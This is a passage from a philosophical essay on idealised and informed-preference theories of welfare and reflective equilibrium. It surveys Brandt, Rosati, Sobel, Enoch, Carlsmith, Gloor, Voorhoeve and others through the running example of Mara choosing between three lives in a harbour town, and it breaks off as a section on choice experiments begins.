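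Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. If 50 of 100 equally plausible courses of reflection led Mara to Q, 30 to P and 20 to R, the spread would be large. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Mara would be muddled if she longed for independence in P and for company in R. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Mara as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

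Making Mara more the person she wished to be could reduce the spread or increase it. If she wishes she minded disapproval less, her extrapolated self will fear it less on every course, and the results may agree more often. But if she cannot decide whether she would rather belong or stand apart, that uncertainty could affect hundreds of later decisions and increase the spread. Yudkowsky advises that an AI that finds too much spread and muddle should stop and ask for help rather than guess.

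### One set of facts, many descriptions

All these procedures give a person facts, and she cannot take in a fact without representing it in some way. Velleman (1988) based an objection to Brandt on this. The same facts can be presented in different words, images and orders, each of which may move a person differently. "You will never have to eat alone" and "you will never get an evening to yourself" might describe the same week in Mara's town. Both are accurate and can be vivid. Mara might want P after a hundred repetitions of the first, but R after a hundred repetitions of the second. If so, there is no fact about what she would want given the facts until somebody chooses how to describe them, and the facts don't determine which description to choose. Giving her both descriptions doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must still decide which comes first and how long she dwells on each.

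A defender of Brandt can reply that a preference is settled only if it would appear under every accurate and vivid description, and that options have no ranking where no preference is settled. In the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this literature by the online writer gwern, one reader similarly compares an account of well-being to a definition of baldness, which is no worse for failing to classify every head. This is a good reply if most of a person's preferences stay the same under every such description. But Mara's wants are closely balanced, so a change of wording could easily tip them, and she might learn only that P, Q and R have no ranking.

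The defender could also say that Mara needs to experience each life more than she needs descriptions of it, since a week in the town would give her something that another description would not. But then an informed self must somehow have experienced a great many lives.

### Whether one mind can compare incompatible lives

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes many people's ideal of a bird's-eye view from which they could see all their possible lives and know what it would be like to live them. Rosati and Sobel both argue that no such view is available.

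Sobel considers how an informed self could acquire the experience. She might live the lives one after another, but each would affect the next. A person who has had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, if Mara came to R after thirty years of P, she would live it as an exile, and wouldn't discover what R is like for someone who has never belonged to a town like P. To prevent this, she might forget each life before starting another. She would then judge each life from within it, and might rank P highest at the end of P and R highest at the end of R. There is no obvious reason to expect these rankings to agree, or rule for combining them if they don't.

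She might instead recover all her memories at once and judge the lives together. Rosati doubts that anyone could do this and still have a point of view. Norlin (1995), in a review, explains the doubt by contrasting lives with ice cream. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not affect a person's later tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which of her sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change her personality so readily that she had none of her own with which to prefer one of them.

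Norlin thinks that Rosati has raised difficulties for the adviser without proving her impossible. *Against utilitarianism* collects further replies. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could judge a life without taking up its viewpoint, and doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Stephen Campbell suggests that the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is only roughly right, since people accept such rankings of ice cream flavours. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument works only if the procedure must never err, and that no moral system could meet that standard.

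I think a more modest standard of information gives the best reply.

Norlin points out that Rosati's objection is to an adviser who knows everything. An adviser who knows only what the person herself could know need not take on a different character for each life. Mara could spend a winter in the town, then talk to people who left it and people who stayed. She would compare the three lives with imperfect knowledge, but her character would stay the same throughout. The drawback is that a person with little imagination could learn little this way, and might never discover a life she would have loved.

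### Whether the adviser has any authority

Even if a fully informed adviser is possible, the person she advises may have no reason to listen. Norlin reports Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how the friends feel, her adviser must empathise with them. If the woman herself lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

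This is especially awkward for theories that tie a person's good to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories are appealing because if a person's good had nothing to do with what moves her, it would be hard to say why she should take an interest in it. Yet Loeb argues that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the person that even what the counterpart wanted for her might have no bearing on her good. Sobel suggested that the counterpart might even find the ordinary person so pathetic as to wish her dead.

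Loeb also has practical doubts, since learning enough could take lifetimes and each new piece of information might overturn the last verdict. Brandt's limit to the science of the person's own day shortens the task, but it makes Mara's good depend on when she lives. Two women with her character and circumstances, living a century apart, could have different goods only because psychologists had learned something in between. Gwern answers that human limits on learning need not apply to an idealised mind, because the laws of physics allow many kinds of mind besides ours. That may deal with the practical doubts, but it makes the problem of authority worse, because Mara has less reason to listen to an adviser who is less like her.

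Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, gives a better reply by including a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser's recommendation reflects something she already cares about. Sobel (2009), now defending informed-desire theories against a different attack, adds in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a good need not feel alien to someone just because she didn't know she would like it. Visitors ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires she formed on their advice might not be her own. Mara can therefore give weight to an adviser's recommendation if her present motives and ideals would lead her to accept it once she had the information. Q may pass this test more easily than P, because P would replace many of the motives she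 would use to judge it.

### What justifies idealising at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should improve a person's wants before consulting them. We have a reason to replace a watch's flat battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would always be right, and a flat battery would be no defect. Subjectivists hold that a person's wants make things good for her. If they improve her wants to get closer to what is really good for her, they seem to admit an independent truth about it. If they do it only because the results look more plausible, they are adjusting the theory to fit answers they reached in some other way.

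Enoch also considers the defence that idealising matches ordinary practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. He replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it helps them judge what is good independently of their preferences. He exempts theorists who openly set out to revise ordinary ideas about value. Sobel observes that this is a large exemption, since Brandt, Railton and several others presented their theories as revisions of this kind.

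Sobel's own answer is that there are independent facts to track, but they concern what the options are like, not which is good. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, vary their order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour should win. Comparing possible lives takes the same care. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and in that sense does not really want the one she would get. A subjectivist who thinks people benefit from getting what they want therefore has a reason to consult wants based on an accurate forecast of what they would get.

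Enoch disputed this in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But even if Sobel's answer is right, it justifies only changes that make the forecast more accurate, such as giving Mara more information and a better imagination. It doesn't justify making her less afraid of disapproval, unless the fear distorts her picture of the options. Yudkowsky's condition that she be more the person she wished to be needs a separate defence. The obvious defence is that she herself wishes to be that person, though Carlsmith warns that using idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure would be circular.

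### Theories that use actual wants

Someone who counts people's actual wants does not face Enoch's question, but mistaken wants then seem to be a problem. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that the problem comes mainly from asking people to rank whole lives in advance. Heathwood would instead assess each life by weighing the person's satisfied wants in that life against her unsatisfied ones, taking account of their intensity.

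For example, Heathwood wants to go cycling and doesn't know that it will rain. If his present preference determined what was best for him, he should go. But if he goes, he will strongly want to be out of the rain, whereas at home he will only wish the weather were better. Judged by the desires he would have in each case, staying at home is better for him, and this judgement doesn't require idealising his preferences.

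Eden Lin defended a similar view in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). Lin argues that the attitude that counts is the one a person has towards something in the life where she gets it. This deals with one of Sobel's examples, a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. He likes pineapple in the life in which he eats it, so we needn't ask what a better-informed version of him would want. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* likewise holds that what matters is how a person feels about a life while leading it.

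Information still matters in these theories, because whoever compares the lives must predict what the person would want in each. Some mistakes need no correction. If Alfred never discovers that his puppy is a robot, his desire for it to be happy still goes unsatisfied, because the robot cannot be happy. Other mistakes are about means. Mara may want the yard open only because she believes that it keeps the harbour clear. The philosopher Donald Hubin would count only what people want for its own sake, so keeping the yard open would do nothing for her if the harbour silted up anyway. Enoch replies that this restriction needs a justification as much as idealising does.

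Counting wants within a life is less convincing when something has shaped the wants to fit the life, as the billionaire's pill would. People also adapt their wants to oppression, which is one reason many subjectivists idealise. Stéphane Lemaire's *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues against using ideal conditions, such as autonomy, to erase or replace these wants. This view protects people from outsiders who would dismiss what they care about. It also means that if P changed Mara's values thoroughly enough, her old convictions would have little weight in judging how well she lived there.

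The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. He holds that subjectivists must idealise, but not in the way most of them suppose. In earlier work he proposed that something is good for a person if she would judge it good for her once her judgements were coherent and complete. On that proposal, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart can keep her judgement that a happy marriage would be good for her, but she is mistaken in thinking that this marriage would be happy.

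Making her judgements coherent could help Mara where learning more facts might not. She may be fully informed both when she judges that it is good for her to share the town's values and when she judges that it is good to live among people with different convictions. To make these judgements coherent, she has to work out what each covers. She might conclude that she wants to share the town's loyalties but not all of its opinions.

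### How much to correct

One advantage of a light correction is that somebody could carry it out. Fumagalli illustrates this with a method from Bernheim and another economist, Antonio Rangel. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If Mara chooses Q over R however we word the question, Q ranks above R. If her choice between P and Q changes with the wording, their order stays open, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Suppose she rejected R because she thought no bus ran in winter, but the timetable shows that one does. If she would have chosen R without that error, an economist can discard her original choice. Inconsistent answers can also yield a range. If she would pay $20 a month to keep the yard open under one wording and $50 under another, its value to her lies between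 those amounts.

Robert Sugden and other economists object that such methods assume an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychology gives no evidence of one. Fumagalli replies that an economist can check preferences for accuracy and consistency without assuming that such an agent exists. He accepts that judgements about welfare depend partly on assumptions about value, and that the amount of information a person needs may vary with the choice. So even a light correction involves some judgement, but a dispute about a bus timetable is far easier to settle than one about what Mara would want after thirty years of thought.

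In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo points out that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational self might also leave the actual person indifferent, or even upset. Fanciullo distinguishes genuine preferences, which reflect what attracts a person, from behavioural preferences, which include everything that disposes her to choose. Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband she would stay sober, although the wine attracts her more. A more rational Jill might well make the same choice and still not be drawn to the water. A fully informed Mara might likewise choose Q out of duty to her neighbours, though the extra information would not make that life attractive to her.

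The case for a deep correction is that some errors would remain even if a person learned simple facts, such as those in a timetable. The man who campaigns against green shoes is mistaken about himself, and Fred would still hate Steve after learning many facts about him. If Mara has never belonged anywhere, she may badly misjudge what belonging is like even if all her beliefs about the town are true. Arbital also includes an example in which the ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence, and would supposedly have told it to promote a glorious death in battle. Better facts about battles might not have changed their minds. Some philosophers doubt that any depth of correction is enough. Arneson, whose own procedure is very demanding, later gave up subjective theories of welfare for an objective list.

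How far to correct a person's preferences may depend on who is correcting them. Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because their predictions are too unreliable and their urge to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good" is too strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should defer to him.

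How much weight we give an idealised preference may also depend on whether it is an instruction or a warning. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If a distant version of Mara would tell her to adopt P for reasons she cannot follow, she can reasonably hesitate. If it would warn her that she will regret losing her convictions, she should take that more seriously, because after adopting P she may lack the values that would make her want to go back.

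Mara can also ask for a deeper correction to her preferences than a friend could properly make uninvited. A friend can tell her about the winter bus without asking permission. But the friend should find out whether she wishes to lose her fear of disapproval before working out what she would want without it. If she does, she may readily recognise the resulting preferences as her own.

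## Checking whether idealised preferences would hold under further reflection

Suppose Mara has gone through one of these procedures and now prefers Q, the life in which she joins in but keeps some convictions of her own. Before anyone relies on this idealised preference, they can test it in three ways.

- Endorsement: does she approve, after the procedure, of the preferences she now has?
- Order: would the same experiences and arguments have led her to the same preferences in a different order?
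- Continuation: would she keep these preferences if she did more reflection of the same kind?

Preferences that fail the order test are path-dependent. If preferences pass the continuation test, they are reflectively stable, at least under that kind of reflection.

A preference can pass one test and fail another. Carlsmith's Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. If the desire remained however long she reflected and in whatever order, it would pass the order and continuation tests but fail the endorsement test. Carlsmith's Cindy tries to raise people's average well-being. She endorses this aim, and the arguments she knows might have led her to it in any order. But she hasn't thought much about its implications, such as that adding happy people makes the world worse if they are slightly less happy than everyone else. If she reflected on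 such cases, she would try to raise total well-being instead, so her aim fails the continuation test.

### A novel that turns its readers into egoists

Carlsmith's hardest example is a novel that regularly convinces its readers to become egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convince her too. Her idealised preferences are egoistic if her idealisation procedure includes reading the novel, but excluding it requires someone to decide in advance which books may change her mind.

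After reading the novel, she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live, though before reading it she might call the same change brainwashing. The endorsement test cannot settle which description is right, because the egoist endorses her egoism. The continuation test may not help either, since she might read for another forty years without changing her mind again.

The order test could show that her conversion depended on reading the novel early, if she would have found it shallow after ten years of nursing. But Carlsmith also raises the possibility of an idea so powerful that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, however carefully she proceeds. A preference based on that idea would pass all three tests, but her present self might still think that something had gone wrong.

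Another way to tell brainwashing from insight is to look at how the persuasion works. If an orator could have convinced her of anything, her new conviction probably has little to do with its merits. The novel, by contrast, may persuade people only because of what it says about egoism, in which case the same author could not have written an equally persuasive book in favour of cruelty. Carlsmith finds this criterion helpful but too crude. Most people who love their hometown would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, yet few would call that brainwashing. Mara's attachment to the boatyard is similar, since in another town she might have become attached to something else.

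### What makes one procedure the right one

To show the limits of idealisation, Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose one goal, making paperclips, is written into a particular part of its program. We could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing its goal. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. Their beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are mixed up together, and idealisation is supposed to turn the mixture into coherent values. We therefore can't pick the right procedure by checking that it leaves a person's values unchanged, because on this theory her values are whatever the procedure produces.

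Full information does not settle what a person should value, even though requiring it is the most appealing way to choose a procedure without consulting her own attitudes. Once she knows everything, she has no reason to hold back in case she learns more. But Carlsmith points out that if Humeans are right that facts can't determine what we should want for its own sake, then having all the facts won't determine it or settle a conflict between two such wants. Mara could know exactly how every day of P and R would feel and still have to decide how much she cares about belonging and how much about independence.

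People who design these procedures usually add further requirements, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood. Carlsmith asks why a cool hour should have more authority than a hot one. The same difficulty arises within reflective equilibrium, where someone must decide how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases. One suggestion is to borrow the weights that work in science, where we can check the results. But if there is no independent truth about value, it is unclear why a method that finds truth in physics should have authority over questions of value.

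Perhaps the person should choose for herself how to reflect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that the usual requirements for reflection, including full information, enough time and freedom from pressure, are themselves meta-preferences. If so, nobody can say what Mara's idealised preferences are without consulting her views about how to reflect.

However, her views may conflict. If she is torn between thinking alone and thinking with her neighbours, she needs a procedure to settle the conflict, but the conflict is about which procedure to use. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to choose one by the best voting method. It is also unclear why meta-preferences should have so much power. Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and also wants not to want this. Both are desires, so we need a reason to let the second eliminate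 the first.

Giving the person's present attitudes the final say also makes them infallible, because they determine the procedure for assessing everything else she wants but are never assessed themselves. Someone who is happy to read any book will read the egoist novel, and someone who prefers to stop inquiring early will count as fully idealised while still badly misinformed. In practice, people do question their methods. If Mara learned that her favourite way of reflecting would lead her to give up a friendship she treasures, she could reasonably take this as a reason to distrust the method.

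That suggests asking what she would think about procedures once she was idealised, but this is circular, because we'd have to know how to idealise her first. We could break the circle by accepting any procedure that she would approve of after going through it, but far too many procedures meet this condition. The reader of the novel is glad she read it, but a man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well be glad he was brainwashed. Self-endorsement is therefore very weak evidence for a procedure that can change the standards by which a person endorses things.

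Adding more checks does not create a natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years more. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Someone making a practical decision can stop when she runs out of time. But under the theory, the output of the ideal process makes things valuable, so any stopping point that a better process might correct looks arbitrary.

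### Hoping that reflection converges

These problems would matter much less if every sensible procedure led a given person to the same values. Whether that would happen depends partly on human psychology, and Wei Dai leaves the question open in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*.

Wei Dai considers six alternatives. In the first two, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings either come to share those values or combine them with idiosyncratic ones. In the third, there are no such facts, but there are right and wrong ways to turn a person's emotions, drives and circular preferences into consistent preferences. In the fourth and fifth, even those facts don't exist. Each person's reflection might still converge, in which case she could reasonably call the result her real values. Or it might diverge, so that what she ends up wanting depends on things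 like whether she drank a cup of coffee before starting, or which philosophical argument she came across first. In the sixth, there aren't even any facts about what is rational.

On some of these views, convergence would not show that a person has the right values. In a discussion of the list, Wei Dai agrees that if there are right and wrong ways to form preferences, someone could reach a stable set of values by a process that always leads to them, and those values could still be wrong for her. If there are no right or wrong ways, there is nothing more for her to get wrong once her values pass the tests of order and continuation.

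Reflection might also never end. The online post *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* notes that philosophers usually use the term for a temporary agreement among a person's judgements, which a new argument can upset. Other people use it for the final state she would reach after considering every possible argument. A person might have several such final states, or none if she kept moving between a few views as she revisited old arguments. So even if Mara's principles and judgements agree today, she still has not passed the continuation test.

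Carlsmith guesses that the outcome of a person's reflection is fairly sensitive to its starting point. Experiments in which people reconsider their choices provide evidence about this only over minutes or weeks, and there are no observations of reflection lasting a thousand years.

### Living without a single answer

If reflection does not converge, we can tolerate some vagueness, just as we can call some people bald without knowing exactly how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith notes that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats. Doing so would therefore be a mistake by the standards of almost all of them. Tolerating vagueness works well for ruling out bad options, but it works less well for Mara, because all her options have some merit.

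Carlsmith prefers to treat idealised selves as advisers whose recommendations a person may accept or reject. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, see other people's lives vividly and try out different histories, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a lot, but then imagines it copying itself, building new kinds of minds and founding a civilisation. At first he would still defer to the ghosts, but as they became stranger, he would be less and less sure that their values had any claim on him.

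One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it. On this view, the friend's preferences under certain conditions are one more fact for him to consider, and in deciding how to respond, he partly makes himself into a certain kind of person.

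This reply avoids the circle, but it gives up the original hope that idealisation would provide an authoritative standard of value. Carlsmith admits he can't fully explain how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. The reply also helps Mara more than it helps a friend or official trying to judge her life, because they can't make the choice for her. They can only report what her advisers would recommend and how far those advisers agree.

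Someone who wants to keep more of the original standard could idealise in small steps. Mara would approve each step before taking it, and the slightly wiser Mara would choose the next one. She would be unlikely to agree to brainwashing at the start. But each step can change her a little, so a long series of approved steps could still lead to a life she would have refused at the beginning.

### Deciding when to stop

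Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, has looked more closely at what a person would do inside such a procedure. He distinguishes the reflection environment, which is the set of options available to her, from her reflection strategy, which is how she uses them. His favourite environment is a comfortable retreat with an AI adviser and simulations. She could use the simulations to find out, for example, what a copy of herself would value if it read two philosophers in the opposite order.

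People with an open-minded strategy try to learn as much as possible before committing themselves. People with a conservative strategy start with convictions, which Gloor defines as opinions they protect from change. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes. Even an open-minded person must eventually become more conservative, or her reflection will never produce an answer.

If there were moral truths to discover, someone reflecting on her values could form convictions once she saw them. Gloor thinks there probably aren't any, or at least none that settle every important question, and that reflection therefore has no obvious stopping point. Wondering what to value might feel the same even with more information and time, so someone waiting for the right answer to stand out might wait forever.

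She also can't begin reflecting without making some value judgements. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her conclusions. If she invites other people, she may want to impress them, or become more sympathetic to the values of those she loves. A peaceful retreat where nobody needs help might make her less likely to devote her life to an urgent cause. Gloor also suggests she might grow more attached to her principles each time she brings her views into equilibrium, which would give the arguments she met early an advantage over later ones. Since she has to trust her judgement about all this to design the retreat, Gloor asks why she shouldn't also trust some of her present values.

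Gloor argues that a person has nothing to lose from further reflection only if she has no firm values to begin with. An altruist who picks up an egoist novel, for example, is risking something she cares about now. Gloor is responding to the argument that people should always reflect more, because they gain by following reflection if it converges and lose nothing if it doesn't, since all the end points are then equally good.

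Gloor therefore thinks it can be reasonable to form some convictions early. A person has good reason to do so if she understands the alternatives well enough to state them as their supporters would, or if she doubts her ability to resist unwanted changes during reflection. She has good reason to keep reflecting if she feels unsure, or suspects that she doesn't yet see all the options. Gloor doesn't think other people's different intuitions are, on their own, a good enough reason to keep reflecting. Mara should be especially careful about this, since any disagreement with her neighbours may make her want to think again, whether or not they have a good argument.

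Protecting convictions is risky, because a bigot can protect a prejudice in the same way. Being able to state the other side's case fairly reduces the risk, though some people can do that and remain bigots.

### When the standard itself changes

Even a person who reflects well throughout her life may use different standards at different stages. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve explains why some changes of preference are harmless while others undermine the attempt to measure welfare by preferences.

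A person's limited preferences rank situations while her tastes and values stay fixed. Her extended preferences also rank the tastes and values she might have. Suppose a woman cares only about pleasure and plans to celebrate her birthday at a fish restaurant. By that day, she prefers steak. Her limited preferences have changed, but she still ranks everything by pleasure, so we can use pleasure to compare a fish dinner for someone who likes fish with a steak dinner for someone who likes steak.

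Voorhoeve's main example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker. If he became a banker, he would acquire a banker's values and stop caring about art. To measure how well each life satisfies Paul's extended preferences, Voorhoeve gives the best combination of life and values a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. He then uses Paul's attitudes to gambles between those two to score every other combination.

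As an artist, Paul thinks it would be best to be a successful artist with an artist's values, and worst to be a struggling artist with a banker's values. He rates his present life at 0.8, meaning he values it the same as an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He rates the life of a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, because he thinks a life devoted to art is better. But if he became that banker, he would consider it the best life possible and rate it at 1.

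We could judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it. Becoming a banker would then raise his welfare from 0.8 to 1, although he now thinks it would be a change for the worse. Under this method, whatever would help him become a contented banker also counts as more valuable than whatever would help him remain an artist. The method gives no weight to his interest in having the values he wants to have, which Voorhoeve considers central to a human life. Someone without that interest could not be fully committed to a friend or a cause, because full commitment includes wanting to go on caring about them.

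If we judge both lives by Paul's present values instead, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes one anyway, and somebody then offers to turn him back into an artist. The offer would count as a benefit to him even though he no longer holds the values that make it one. A weighted average of his old and new values doesn't solve the problem. If Paul had an artist's values for thirty years and has had a banker's for ten, an average weighted by time could imply that art appreciation classes would improve his life, although he sees no value in them.

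The billionaire's pill raised a similar problem, but many people would dismiss the desires it produced as the result of manipulation. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's values change without coercion, oppression or damage to his thinking, perhaps through the company of friends. He also assumes that Paul's preferences at each stage are the ones he would have after ideal deliberation with full information. Paul could therefore pass the endorsement test both as an artist and as a banker, so asking him to reflect further would not tell us which set of preferences to rely on.

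Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should instead use a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, success in one's main projects and the life one wants with family and friends. The list would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want. Such a list would help a government compare its citizens' lives. It would be less useful to Mara, because she may have good health and good friends in both P and Q, and she wants to know which set of values to live by.

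### Whether different people would end up agreeing

Mara may not want to copy her neighbours' mistakes. She might prefer to share the values they would have after reflecting properly. But the town has such values only if its people would reach roughly the same ones through reflection.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead different people to the same views. They ask whether future people, with help from advanced AI, would agree on what makes the future good. They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will take them far apart. We have done so little moral reflection that our present agreement is weak evidence about whether we would still agree after much more of it.

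The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together, but strong reasons might. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also explain why people might agree now without sharing basic values. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different aims want them. People also have reasons to fit in with those around them, and outward conformity can turn into belief. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

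If value depends on what people would want after idealisation, there are too many open questions for everyone to answer them all the same way. Two people who both wanted to maximise happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it. They might also choose different idealisation procedures, for instance by giving different weight to simplicity or by being more or less willing to abandon their original views. People are more likely to agree if there is an objective moral truth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many would find it strange and might not be motivated to follow it. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with bargaining between people who still disagree.

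*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses computer simulations to study how easily people who reflect separately would agree. Each simulated agent starts with a rule and considers cases one at a time. When the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Two agents who begin with the same views and face the same case can make different choices, and each choice affects which conflicts arise later.

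An agent in the model always reaches an equilibrium, but a community of agents rarely converges on a small number of equilibria. Agents can reach different equilibria even if they share their starting rules, their intuitions and their way of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model to favour agreement, so they don't expect real people who reflect separately to converge more. The simulated cases are just strings of yes-or-no features, and real moral questions might give people firmer guidance. Still, the simulations suggest that when a real community does agree, its members' influence on one another has probably helped.

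If that is true of Mara's town, her neighbours might never have agreed about the boatyard had each thought about it alone. There may then be no single set of values that they would all hold on reflection, in which case a wish to share those values would not be a wish for anything definite.

### Mara reflects in company

Suppose Mara does all her reflecting in the town, talking to her neighbours every day, and comes to prefer P. She endorses this preference and is glad that her old convictions have gone. She prefers P whether she hears the arguments for independence before or after the arguments for belonging. Ten more years of the same conversations make her more certain. P passes all three tests, but it may have passed because her preference for conformity influenced her reflection throughout. Whenever she considered an argument, she could see which conclusion would bring her closer to the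 people around her.

A reply to *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* explains why this can happen. Some judgements are correct only if other people share them, such as which side of the road to drive on or whether to address strangers by their first names. These judgements can have several stable end points. If Mara wants to value whatever the people around her value, she could settle on boats in this town or football in another, and pass all three tests either way.

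Anyone checking her preferences should therefore test her preference for conformity separately from the values she picks up through it. Her love of boats might depend entirely on where she reflects, while her wish to share her neighbours' concerns stays the same everywhere. In that case, the wish is a much stronger candidate for an idealised preference than the love of boats.

To find out how much the company matters, a judge would have to vary it. Sending her away to think alone isn't enough, because solitude has effects of its own. Suppose that she reflects in four settings, and that in each one her ranking passes all three tests:

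| Where Mara reflects | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In the town, among her neighbours | P, Q, R |
| Alone | Q, R, P |
| Among people who left the town | Q, R, P |
| In a mixed group with no common view | Q, P, R |

She ranks Q above R in every setting, so a judge can be fairly confident that Q is better than R by her own values. Her ranking of P and Q depends on the setting, and counting the rows would not settle which is better, because somebody chose which settings to include. The table also does not prove that her preference for P is a distortion. She may be able to see what is good about sharing the town's whole outlook only while living among people who share it.

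To investigate why Mara prefers P, a judge could change one thing at a time. If she learned something about belonging that outsiders miss, she should still prefer P for a while after she leaves, when she remembers the experience clearly but her neighbours are gone. If she stops preferring it as soon as she has new companions, she was probably going along with the people around her. The judge could also tell her, if it were true, that half the town privately disagrees with its official opinions. If she prefers P because of the merits of those opinions, she should still prefer P after hearing this.

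### Signs that a preference is unstable

Real people can't live through four versions of their own reflection, so a friend who wants to know whether Mara's preference would last has to rely on how she talks and behaves now. One warning sign is that she favours P after dinner with her neighbours and R after a phone call from an old friend, although she learned nothing new from either. Another is that she keeps returning to the same arguments and finds a different one decisive each time.

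Her friend can also ask why she trusts the way she reached her view. If she can only say that it led her to the right values, she has given the same answer as the reader of the egoist novel. She gives a better answer if she can point to something she cared about before she changed her mind, such as wanting to understand people before judging them.

Mara's behaviour when she isn't reflecting matters too. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that people haven't reached a real equilibrium if their theories conflict with what they can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. Mara may conclude in a long discussion that she should live apart, and then spend every Saturday at the harbour hoping somebody will ask her to help with the boats. Her conclusion might still be right, since people are sometimes weak-willed, but she hasn't yet taken account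 of something she evidently wants.

A preference that she keeps by avoiding certain people or books is harder to interpret. Gloor would allow her to protect a conviction she has thought about carefully. Her friend could ask her to explain the view she is avoiding and what she fears it would do to her. If she can't describe the view in terms its supporters would accept, she may not know what she is rejecting.

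Her friend should also find out why she stopped reflecting when she did. She may have run out of time, or found that several months of new conversations no longer changed her mind. If she kept reflecting whenever she disagreed with her neighbours and stopped as soon as she agreed with them, she would probably have ended up agreeing with whichever town she lived in.

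## What experiments show when people reconsider their choices

Researchers can ask people to reflect briefly on their choices, for example by spending an hour with their earlier answers or a weekend in organised discussion, and see what changes. Most of these experiments use gambles or survey questions, which leave an exact record of each person's first choice. Researchers can therefore apply the three tests of stability on a small scale, though they can't test whether Mara would still prefer Q after thirty years of reflection.

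### Arguments against a person's own choice

The oldest experiments test whether people will give up a choice once they see that it breaks a rule of rational choice. The best-known example is a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million the first time and the chance of $5 million the second time.

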